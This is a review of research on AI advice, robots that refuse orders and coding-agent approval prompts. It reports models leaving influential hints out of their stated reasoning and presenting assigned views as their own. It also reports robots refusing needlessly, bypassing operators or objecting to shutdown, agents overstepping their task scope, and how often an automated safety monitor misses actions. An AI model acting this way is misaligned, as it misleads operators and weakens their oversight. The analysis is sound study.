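More argument doesn't always change behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person, or received no advice. The models gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often than human advisers did, but final donations did not differ between the three groups. Arguments may have less effect on what people do with their own money than on how they answer a physics question.

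### An AI that argues against the operator's plan

Most of these models argued for an answer of their own. A model can also act as a devil's advocate and challenge whatever the operator or group currently favours. Teams sometimes give this job to a member, but *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) points out that people argue poorly for things they don't believe, and that colleagues may dislike them for trying. A language model doesn't need to believe a position to argue for it well, and it has no standing in the team to lose.

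The instructions can be simple. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) includes a prompt for groups choosing between job applicants. The model must identify the current favourite and make a strong case for a rival in no more than 75 words, without making up facts about the applicants.

Han and Martelaro tested a dissenting agent with 45 design students who were redesigning a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, 15 students reviewed their work without help, and another 15 worked through written guidance on conflicts between the people affected. The other 15 used an agent based on the same guidance. The agent raised four objections from the viewpoint of residents or city staff, then four more after the students had marked which objections were useful and which decisions they considered settled.

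| Average per student | Unaided review | Written guidance | Dissenting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes a design effective (out of 7) | 4.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Activity changed their design thinking (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.1 | 5.3 |

Students with the agent and students with the written guidance both edited significantly more ideas than those who reviewed their work unaided. The two groups did not differ significantly from each other on any measure in the table. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from thinking about who would object, which doesn't require an AI that argues.

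The agent's objections were more specific, though. One student had proposed that the website automatically merge duplicate reports. The agent objected that residents might feel this devalued their efforts, so the student changed the design to add each person's name to the existing report. Some students with only the written guidance got stuck, and three neither added nor revised anything.

The results support the case for scrutinizing one's own plan. The students marked about half of the objections useful and a quarter not useful, so they did not accept everything the agent produced. The agent also offered no rival design that they could simply adopt. However, no outside judge rated the finished designs, so the study can't show that more editing made them better. Han and Martelaro also warn that students may treat an idea as tested once it has survived an AI's objections, even though nobody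 who would use the website has seen it.

Dissent may be less helpful to a group that already gets advice from an AI. *Who Does What?* (2026) quotes a finding by Chiang and colleagues that a devil's advocate meant mainly to challenge the majority's opinion had "limited impacts" on how appropriately groups used the AI's advice. Some people treated the devil's advocate like a person, which Chiang and colleagues think made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss.

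### Reasons the model may not have used

Even a sound argument may not be the reason a model gave its answer. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces readers, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The scout robot's sentences came directly from the model it used to make decisions, but a language model's written rationale is not guaranteed to come from the process that produced its answer.

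Researchers can't directly observe why a language model gave an answer, so they test indirectly whether its stated reasoning is faithful. One method is to add a hint to the question. If the hint changes the answer, faithful reasoning should mention it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises experiments in which models often used such hints but left them out of their stated reasoning. Another method is to insert a mistake into the model's written reasoning. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that step.

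Newer models that reason at length before answering may do better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without this reasoning, though the study used only one kind of hint. *Faithful or Fabricated?* cites another in which reasoning models still seldom disclosed the hints that had influenced them. These findings are compatible, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still leave out a lot.

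Asking a model for its reasons can also change its answer. In an experiment on housing policy, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that asking three models for a rationale before they chose changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. An operator who asks a model to explain an earlier answer may therefore get reasons for a different answer.

People have a similar weakness. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly switched. But an operator can often guess the unstated interests of a colleague they know, which is harder to do with a model.

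In two of the studies above, the models defended their answers because of instructions that participants couldn't see. GPT-5.4 presented an assigned ranking as its own judgment, and Jones and colleagues told their models which answer to defend. Students who had encountered the always-wrong assistant and received feedback knew that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely.

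How much it matters whether an assistant's stated reason actually led to its answer depends on what the operator uses the reason for. If an argument about a sourdough starter is valid, the operator can accept its conclusion whatever produced it. But suppose an assistant says it recommends a supplier because of its delivery times, when a line in the supplier's brochure actually influenced the choice. The operator could confirm the delivery times and still not know why the assistant chose that supplier, or whether it would choose the same one without the brochure.

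## Robots that decline an order

An operator who disagrees with a language model's argument can ignore it, but if a robot refuses an order and she needs the job done, she has to persuade it, override it, do the job herself or wait.

### The guide dog at the kerb

If a blind person tells her guide dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog stays where it is. Trainers teach dogs to do this, and researchers call it intelligent disobedience, which means refusing an order because carrying it out would defeat an aim both sides share. The owner wants to cross the road safely and would not have given the order if she had known about the car.

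The refusal is usually temporary. *R-HTN* (2026) describes planning software that can depart from a user's commands when they conflict with its standing rules, but still tries to achieve what the user wants. It compares this to a dog that waits until the road is clear and then crosses, a behavior the writer Ira Chaleff calls "pause and assess". Coding agents that stop to ask for approval also postpone an action rather than refuse it.

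Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out a five-step model of how a machine could do what the dog does. A guide robot at the kerb would:

1. keep in mind its standing aim, which is the handler's safety;
2. interpret the order, "go forward";
3. infer the handler's plan, such as crossing here to reach a shop;
4. check whether the plan conflicts with the standing aim;
5. if it does, propose another plan, ask a question or refuse.

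The third step lets the robot object early. In one of Mirsky's examples, the handler asks for a turn that is safe in itself but leads towards a crossing she can't manage. The robot can suggest a different route before they reach the crossing. But the handler may intend to stop before then, so it would be better for the robot to ask than to refuse.

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically, with a leader who chooses actions and a follower who knows more about the hazards. The follower's best strategy gets the pair to the goal if a safe path exists and prevents harm even if none does. The model assumes that hazards do not move, which is not true of traffic.

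### Danger, other duties and inability

Robots can have other reasons for refusing, and *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples. A household robot told to fetch a sandwich may be unavailable or have no ingredients. A robot taxi refuses to drive off-road because it could damage itself. An assistant robot refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic.

The operator's best response to a refusal depends on the robot's reason. If the robot can't do the task because there is no bread, repeating the order is pointless, but buying bread might help. If the robot sees a danger, she can check whether it is real. If it considers another duty more urgent, she may know something that changes which should come first. If the robot only says "no", she has to guess which reason applies.

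The beer is a harder case because the owner isn't missing any facts. He knows he drinks too much and wants the beer anyway. The guide dog's refusal serves an aim its owner already has, while this robot is acting on a view of what is good for him that he may reject.

### Refusing in text but not in action

A language model that refuses dangerous requests in conversation may carry them out when it controls a robot. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks involving objects such as a burner, a toaster and a brick. The models refused 73% of the tasks when a user requested them in text and 19% when the models controlled a simulated robot directly. Six of the models also controlled a physical robot and refused in 18% of 612 trials, compared with 72% in text. Two of these, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 76% and 100% of the text requests, respectively, but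 did not refuse in any of their 201 physical trials.

The models refused the burner task in 51 of 70 text samples but never in one version of the robot-control test. They had the same list of objects in both, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

The physical trials produced one useful kind of refusal. An agent using the Astra model declined half of its toaster trials on the grounds that it "cannot verify that the toaster is unplugged and cool". An operator can respond by unplugging the toaster and repeating the order.

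The more urgent problem with robots like these is failing to refuse an order when they should. How people respond to a refusal matters once the robots refuse reliably.

### "I'm busy"

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, studied a refusal caused by a competing duty. Thirty-eight people played a computer game for about 20 minutes, searching a burning building with a robot teammate. They could put out half of the fires alone but needed the robot's help with the rest. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called it to a fire that needed them both. It was helping somebody evacuate, out of the player's sight, and arrived 30 seconds later.

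Half of the players received the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot couldn't come "right now" because it had to "go help someone evacuate the building first." At nine points in the game, players rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Last rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
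| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust initially fell by 3.85 points without the explanation and 3.21 with it, which Webb and colleagues treat as comparable. Players who had read the explanation later regained nearly all of the trust they had lost, while the others regained about half, and the gap between the groups at the end was statistically significant (*p* = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a refusal and only later consider the reason for it. A designer who asked for ratings straight after the refusal would have concluded that explaining made no difference.

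The players also completed a longer trust questionnaire before and after the game. Scores fell from 70.6 to 64.2 in the "I'm busy" group and from 72.2 to 66.4 in the explanation group. The two falls are almost the same size, so the questionnaire adds little support for the explanation, although Webb and colleagues count it as further evidence because only the fall in the "I'm busy" group was statistically significant. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team fit their account better, since both rose with the explanation and fell without it.

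It is also unclear which part of the longer message helped. "I'm busy" is curt and doesn't indicate when the robot will be free. The explanation gives a reason, but "right now" and "first" also imply that the robot will come soon, which it did. A message such as "I'll be there in 30 seconds" might have worked as well.

The game measured trust, and players could not overrule the robot or call it away from the evacuation. They also had to keep using it for the shared fires, however little they trusted it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people might otherwise have avoided the robot altogether, and suggest measuring behaviour by letting them choose whether to work with it.

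Players also could not check the explanation. The robot was helping someone in both versions of the game, so its refusal was equally justified in both. An idle robot that sent the same message would presumably have regained as much trust. The experiment therefore shows that a good reason can restore trust, but it does not show that people can tell a good reason from an excuse.

### Reading about a refusal

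In another paper called *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) asked 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, to read ten short scenarios in which somebody gives a robot a clearly risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. Each participant read one of three responses, chosen at random for each scenario:

- The robot obeys and lifts the crate.
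- It refuses with concern: "I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others".
- It refuses and offers an alternative, saying that the lift would be unsafe but that it "can bring a dolly".

Participants rated their trust in the obedient robot at 2.84 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.11 for the concerned refusal and 6.20 for the refusal with an alternative. Despite the similar trust ratings for the two refusals, participants judged the refusal with an alternative safer and the concerned refusal more empathic.

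These ratings seem to contradict the results of the firefighting game, where trust almost halved after a refusal. But the readers knew from the start that the order was dangerous, and they had no stake in the crate. A supervisor who gives such an order probably thinks it is safe or has a lorry waiting. The refusal blocks her plan, and she may not believe the robot's reason. The firefighting players were in that position because they faced a fire and could not see the evacuation.

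The scenarios also didn't include a robot that simply said "no", so the study can't show how much voicing a concern or offering an alternative added to a refusal. And because every order was unsafe, it can't show how people judge a robot that refuses for no good reason.

People who receive refusals can dislike them even when the alternative is worse. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants had 18 interactions with an AI system that gave genuine answers, invented answers and, for some participants, refusals. They rated the invented answers as less accurate than the genuine ones, but were still more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. An operator's satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent refuses at the right times.

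Kuzmenko and Shvai used their ratings to help build a simulation in which software learns when a robot should refuse an order. The table compares three robots. Harm is the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed and that had a harmful result.

| | Always obeys | Refuses above a fixed level of risk | Learned when to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 70.2% | 25.8% | 0.5% |
| Refusals per episode | 0 | 10.6 | 19.2 |
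| Share of refusals that were justified | – | 91% | 78% |
| Simulated trust (0 to 1) | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.98 |

The learned policy prevented nearly all of the harm, but partly by refusing more orders it should have obeyed. By these figures, it made about four unjustified refusals per episode, compared with about one for the robot with a fixed limit.

The simulation's near-perfect trust score deserves little weight, because no people took part and the formula raises the score whenever the robot explains a refusal, even if the refusal was unjustified. A real operator who received four needless refusals with polite explanations might well trust the robot less.

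### Blaming a sensor or defending a choice

A robot that has let someone down can try to regain their trust by apologising, explaining, promising to do better or denying responsibility. Researchers call this trust repair. Most trust repair experiments study mistakes, but a refusal is a choice, and people respond differently when an explanation reveals that the robot made a choice.

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared the two directly. Forty-four students took part in two simulated military missions, following a partner who was supposed to lead them around explosives. For half of the students, the partner was a four-legged robot, and for the others it was a human soldier. In each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead. The partner later gave one of two explanations:

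- **Error:** "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive."
- **Choice:** "I advised you to take the quickest route because we had to keep moving."

In both cases, the partner also acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger. The students rated its ability, benevolence (whether it acted in their interests) and integrity from 1 to 5.

| | Error: before explanation | Error: after | Choice: before explanation | Choice: after |
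|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Blaming the sensor improved all three ratings. Admitting to a choice improved only the ability rating, and the benevolence rating fell further. The results were much the same for the robot and the human soldier.

*Effects of Explanations by Robots on Trust Repair in Human-Robot Collaborations* (Bai and Chen, 2024) examines a robot that departed from a person's directions in a navigation task. According to Webb and colleagues, trust recovered best when the robot blamed something external and worst when it blamed its own integrity.

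These results are worrying if the aim is appropriate reliance. A sensor that was too weak to detect one explosive will probably miss the next one too, so an operator who learns of the weakness has reason to rely less on the robot's warnings. But the students rated the robot's ability higher. Some seem to have judged the robot separately from its sensor, writing that it had based its decisions on what the sensor detected. By contrast, if a robot says it put speed ahead of safety, the operator could correct that by changing its instructions.

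Kox and colleagues did not test a partner that gave no explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. But this can't account for the difference between the two explanations, since students walked on after both.

The firefighting robot also explained a choice, and players' trust in it recovered. One plausible reason is that it had put saving another person's life ahead of avoiding a 30-second delay, while the scout had put the schedule ahead of the student's own safety. People may accept a robot's other priorities if they would rank them the same way.

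Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. According to the University of Michigan's account of an experiment by Esterwood and Robert, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after a robot had made three mistakes. Robert also warns that people may start to work around such a robot, which leaves it no chance to show that it has improved. But because the robot in the experiment kept making mistakes, the result doesn't show whether people would also lose trust in a robot that was right to refuse three orders.

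Denial may also make people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation would, as it did in *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf.

### Offering to give up authority

A robot can promise to do better without giving anything up. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested whether such a promise would mean more if the robot also gave up some of its power.

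Thirty people each led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself, while HelperBot followed orders. The participant decided when HelperBot should help RescueBot. After about four minutes, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to help it clear an obstacle or rescue a victim. The order served the mission, but RescueBot gave it without asking the participant.

RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also became more deferential. Instead of announcing "I will remove the fallen tree", it now recommended removing the tree and asked the participant to decide. These participants also got a button that stopped RescueBot from asking HelperBot for help.

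| Average trust | Promise only | Promise and less authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before RescueBot bypassed the participant | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| Just afterwards | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| End of the mission | 58.8 | 55.1 |

Trust kept falling in both groups, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of what RescueBot had done. The button also gave them one more thing to manage in a task that many already found hard to follow.

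The study can't show that surrendering authority fails. Each group had only 15 people, and the simulation slowed down so much that neither repair had a fair test. By the end, each step took more than a second instead of about a tenth of a second, and participants complained about slow robots. The slowness alone could have lowered their trust. Some participants also didn't mind the original offence. One wrote that the robots had "only followed what they were told", and another wrote that full control was unnecessary as long as the robots kept people informed.

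People's use of the button is more informative than their ratings. Nine of the 15 used it to stop RescueBot from requesting help, and five of those nine had allowed requests again by the end. Some people evidently valued being able to restrict the robot but did not want the restriction to be permanent.

### Who should have the final say

The case for letting a robot refuse an order is strongest when the robot has information about a danger that the operator lacks, and when delay would do little harm. As with following advice, a threshold applies. The robot should refuse when the chance of harm is above *D* / (*D* + *H*), where *D* is the loss from refusing a harmless order and *H* is the harm from obeying a dangerous one.

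If being hit by a car is 10,000 times as bad as waiting briefly at the kerb, a guide dog should refuse to cross even when the chance of being hit is only about 0.01%. If a robot's needless refusal could be as harmful as obeying a bad order, for example when a firefighter needs its help to reach a trapped person, the robot should refuse only if obeying is more likely than not to cause harm.

Letting the operator overrule a refusal reduces *D*. If the robot objects by mistake, she loses a few seconds and has to repeat the order, but the task still gets done, so the robot can reasonably object on weaker evidence. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* therefore calls for a chain of command that lets the user override the objection and have the machine carry out the order. But she can also overrule a refusal that was right. This arrangement guards against mistakes she makes because she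 doesn't know some fact, but not against stubbornness or bad intentions, and it requires enough time for her to hear the objection and answer.

The operator's claim to the final say also depends on who would bear the harm. The man who wants a beer is mainly risking his own health, while the supervisor with the overloaded crate is endangering people nearby, who have not agreed to let her decide. When a robot is evacuating somebody, that person also has an interest in whether the operator can call it away.

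Mirsky argues that people should keep "ultimate control", but gives it to the robot's designers. A surgical robot could act against the surgeon's wishes in an emergency if its developers had set the conditions for this under existing regulations. This protects the operator much less than having the final say herself, because the developers are not in the operating theatre and can't know what the surgeon knows about the patient. In another of Mirsky's examples, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The user may have dismissed it because the unusual wording was deliberate, and she will be responsible for the document if the correction changes its meaning.

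Refusing to act is also different from acting against orders. A guide dog that won't step into the road leaves its owner free to wait or take another route, whereas a grammar checker that rewrites a contract against instructions has made the decision for its user. When a robot is unsure, refusing is usually safer, although stopping can be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing.

Mirsky recommends starting with robots that share all of their users' goals, such as guide robots, before moving to areas like law enforcement. That is a sensible order for research, but it postpones the disagreements about priorities and values, where it matters most who has the final say. Mirsky also warns that people could exploit a machine's ability to disobey. Someone who persuades it that a situation justifies ignoring instructions might also get it to ignore its safety rules, so the ability to disobey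 needs its own safeguards.

Even an operator who has the final say might not use it if the robot objects. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...*, let 85 people choose whether to switch off a robot after interacting with it. People left it on more often when it objected. Neither choice was wrong in this experiment, but the same reluctance could stop an operator from shutting down a malfunctioning robot. People hesitated longest when the robot had behaved like a machine until it objected, perhaps because the objection surprised them.

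## Coding agents that ask for approval

Coding agents are language models that can read and edit a project's files and run commands on a computer. When an agent asks for approval, it pauses its work until its operator, a software developer, decides. A developer may face dozens or even hundreds of these decisions in a day.

### A plan, a command or a question

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a password reset feature to a website. The agent can ask her to make a decision by proposing a plan, requesting permission to run a single command, or asking a clarifying question.

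Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes how plans and permission requests work. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and writes a plan before editing any code. It might propose to add a table to the database, build two web pages and send the emails through the company's existing mail service. The developer can then negotiate over the plan. She can approve it, edit its text herself, or tell the agent what to change and wait for a new version.

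In manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The developer sees the command, which might install a package or delete a folder, and approves or refuses it. She can also tell the agent not to ask again about similar commands. If she refuses, the agent usually looks for another way to finish the task.

An operator answers a clarifying question rather than approving or rejecting it. If the agent asks whether password reset links should expire after an hour or a day, the operator's answer becomes part of the agent's instructions.

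When a developer approves a plan in Claude Code, she also chooses how closely to supervise the work. She can let the agent start under an automated check or review each edit herself. If she chooses the automated check, the keystroke that accepts the plan also gives up most of her later chances to object. xAI documents a coding agent that shows the plan for review even when the user has set it to approve everything else automatically.

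### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate can also mean that most proposals were fine. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that a developer approves all the safe ones. Her approval rate is 99.9% if she catches every dangerous command and 100% if she approves everything without reading it. If dangerous commands are that rare, most of the 3% that real users refuse must be safe commands that they didn't want for some other reason, such as the agent taking the wrong approach.

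The figure for plans is more informative, because developers who approved plans by reflex would not have rejected 39% of them. Developers rejected plans at 13 times the rate of commands, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more attention they paid to plans. A plan contains many choices, so there is more to disagree with, and developers probably ask for plans when a task is hard. They also reject plans to request changes, so some rejections may be of plans they would accept with a small change, such as a different mail service. Nobody scored the plans, so we can't tell from the figure whether the developers were right.

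Users' settings are better evidence that they tire of the prompts. Nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules covered almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### A dangerous command among the routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study that tested whether people catch a command they should refuse. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

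Operators refused the command in only 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is much better evidence than the 97%, because every tester faced a request with a known right answer. In the earlier notation, it puts *b*, the share of wrong proposals that people accept, at about 86%. It doesn't give an estimate of *a*, because Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3% of those, as real users do, they were more than four times as likely to refuse the dangerous one, which would mean that some of them were reading the requests.

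The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they receive more of them. It could also reflect reasonable learning, since 50 harmless prompts in a row are evidence that the next will be harmless too. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been people who click through prompts faster anyway.

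The company also ran the same commands through its automated check. This is a second AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The check does not receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it as they persuade people. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The rest of the table can be calculated from the published totals.

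| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If they had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These results may not carry over to developers at work. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. A developer might check a command more carefully if it could delete her own project, but she might also check less carefully because she knows the project well. Anthropic was also arguing for its product, since it published the comparison in the announcement that made the check the default for most individual and small-team subscribers. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for a check to recognise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto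 mode* describes a harder test, in which an earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic warns in the same article against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

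### People who refused more often

Human approval did much better in an experiment by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

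One group approved or refused every action, blocking 59.6% of the overreach and letting through 94.1% of the actions the task required. They had several advantages over the testers in the coding study. Each prompt explained in plain language what the assistant would do and what data, recipient or amount was involved. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third should have been refused, so reading them was worthwhile. The experiment can't show which of these advantages mattered most.

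People also sometimes accepted overreach. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

In a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and asked people about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. People in this group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the group that had to answer all 18 prompts. This is some evidence against fatigue as the main problem, but 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fatigue could still matter in a long coding session. The result suggests that removing routine prompts won't by itself make people block more overreach.

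A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it or have the assistant ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left those decisions until they were busy. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked them about. They blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, though Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment.

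### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers' own accounts suggest that they review commands differently from code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review, including reading sensitive files, using the internet and running destructive commands. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant.

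One reason may be that a developer can inspect a code change after the agent makes it, and again before she releases it. But to judge a command, she has to predict what it will do, often in the middle of other work, and its effects may never appear in the code.

Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They couldn't tell from the survey what caused it, but they point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without studying it can be reasonable.

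Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permission, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three-quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee said that reviewing everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading none of it. These self-reports seem to overstate how carefully developers read, since about six in seven testers approved the planted command, which a careful reader would have refused.

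Approval prompts are part of the problem because they often tell users too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most products show a command only in its raw form, on a single line. Users get much more information when an agent proposes a plan or a file edit, because it shows them the plan itself or a diff of the exact lines that would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The prompt names the script but doesn't show what its code will do, so even an expert who reads every word can't make an informed decision. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

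An obvious remedy is to show what a command will change before the developer approves it. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that such previews will lead to closer review and better decisions, not only more confidence, but they did not test this. Their nearest finding is that developers who inspect diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive kinds of action without close review, but this may only mean that careful developers both inspect diffs and review actions closely. Extra information can also make decisions worse when people don't know how to use it, as happened with RoboLeader's report times.

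They offer three more hypotheses for others to test. One is that developers who watch an agent and interrupt it review its requests less closely. Another is that demanding supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand, rather than approving such code making supervision more demanding. The third is that people review less closely as requests accumulate, and the falling refusal rate among Anthropic's testers already gives this some support.

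### What the agent learns from an answer

A refusal blocks a command without giving the agent a reason. One of the people Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the limits they had tried to set.

When a developer refuses an agent's request, she often wants it to try another approach. If she refuses to let it open a file of customer records, for example, she may be happy for it to test the website with invented ones. But if she meant that it should not use customer data at all, an agent that fetches the same records from elsewhere has overruled her. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people say whether they are refusing one action or a whole approach.

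Approvals are ambiguous too, because a developer who approves the same request 20 times may want the agent to stop asking, or she may be tired and close to a deadline. Some systems use past approvals to learn when to ask. Salerno and colleagues argue that these systems shouldn't treat repeated clicks as a preference. For example, an agent trained on the late-session testers' answers would learn that people don't mind dangerous commands.

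Permission can also cover more than the developer intends. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it used that access to change other projects that were not part of the task.

### Pushing back in real sessions

If developers mostly express disagreement with agents in ways other than refusing commands, counts of refusals will understate how often they disagree. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from developers who chose to record their sessions publicly. The dataset, first released in April, covered almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user prompts by September.

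In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt. The agent stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3%. Pushback includes:

- **corrections**, such as pointing out that the agent overlooked a data field it could have used;
- **rejections**, such as undoing the agent's work and asking for something else;
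- **failure reports**, such as replying that a feature is still broken after the agent has announced that it works.

In one case, a user asked the agent to update a project's README file, but it began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

Developers evidently object to agents' work far more often than a 3% refusal rate suggests. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one turn can contain many commands. A failure report also differs from a refusal because nobody could have known beforehand that the feature wouldn't work. Pushback doesn't mean that the session failed, either. An AI model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100.

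The 46% is approximate because a small language model labelled the prompts. In a check against 100 human labels, it matched the human labels 79% of the time on whether a prompt was pushback and 67% of the time on which kind. The developers were volunteers working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the recording tool. Sessions in which a developer threw away all of the agent's work may not have reached the data, so some of the strongest disagreements are probably missing.

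Interruptions were disproportionately common after the agent handed over a finished plan. Such handovers were the agent's last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns, but made up only 0.1% of its actions overall. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers most often said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky command. Plans may draw more interruptions because they can reveal a misunderstanding or a poor approach, which a single command usually can't.

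Users may also partly replace approving with interrupting. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often. Watching this way catches an agent drifting from the task, but is less useful against a command that does damage too quickly for the user to stop it.

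### Vague requests, misread

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined the sources of such friction in 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot. The data exclude Claude Code, so the results only suggest what happens with agents. The paper defines friction as anything that slows the user's progress, and an AI model found it in 49.7% of conversations.

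The user and the model both contributed in 42.0% of these cases, typically when the user made a vague request and the model misread it. The model alone was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and the user alone was the source in 19.4%.

Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. About half supplied missing information or corrected the model directly, and 22% reworded their request. These direct repairs ended productively 61.8% of the time, and users' attempts to clear up an ambiguity did so 67.1% of the time, while rewording worked less well. Challenging the model's reasoning had one of the highest rates of productive endings, at 81.5%. These figures don't prove that challenging works better, because people may challenge a model mainly when they already know what is wrong. But they are consistent with the idea that new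 information helps more than rewording the same request.

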